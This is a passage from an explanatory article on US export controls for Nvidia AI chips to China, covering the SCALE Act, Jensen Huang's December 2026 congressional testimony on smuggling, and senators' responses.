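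The SCALE Act also puts no limit on quantity. A million H20s would add only 150,000 H100e of arithmetic, but they would add as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s, and memory bandwidth matters most for running many copies of a model. The cap would therefore better address Patel's worry about a million automated hackers. But the Act does give Huang part of what he wants, because Nvidia could keep offering Chinese customers a chip slightly better than Huawei's, with better software, and so keep some of them on CUDA.

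The House Select Committee has urged Congress to pass the SCALE Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The latter would require export licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern. The SCALE Act wasn't in force by the autumn, and Nvidia was still selling H200s under the January rule.

### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Congress called Huang in over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In written remarks for the closed House interview on 1 December, he argued that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry, and that the United States couldn't "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted that national security required some limits, and wrote that within them "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win", as ABC News reports.

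CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang testified for nearly 12 hours and mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", after years of insisting that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips into China.

His statement to the Senate Banking Committee two days later was more cautious than the April interview. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he argues that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. He says that China "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips", but he doesn't mention Huawei or say that China already has enough compute.

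When the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked about smuggling, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The admission weakens his argument about substitution, because buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if Huawei could supply all they needed. It also helps him, because it means that some Nvidia chips get past the controls and already compete with those of its rivals in China.

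Scott, a Republican, gave little weight to the commercial case, saying that the AI race was "not simply about market share" and that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales and of putting profit before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither senator's argument settles whether refusing to sell helps Huawei in the long run.

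Amodei had answered Huang's point about American technology more directly. As Patel relayed it in April, he compared chip sales to Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for nuclear missiles sold to North Korea. Huang called such comparisons "lunacy". They are exaggerated, since most uses of AI chips are harmless, but Amodei's point is fair because a model's ability to attack American software doesn't depend on who made the chips it runs on.

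Huang still has support in the Trump administration, though not from everyone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. The Senate committee wants to hear next from Lutnick, whose department issues the H200 licences. It has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear on 17 December.
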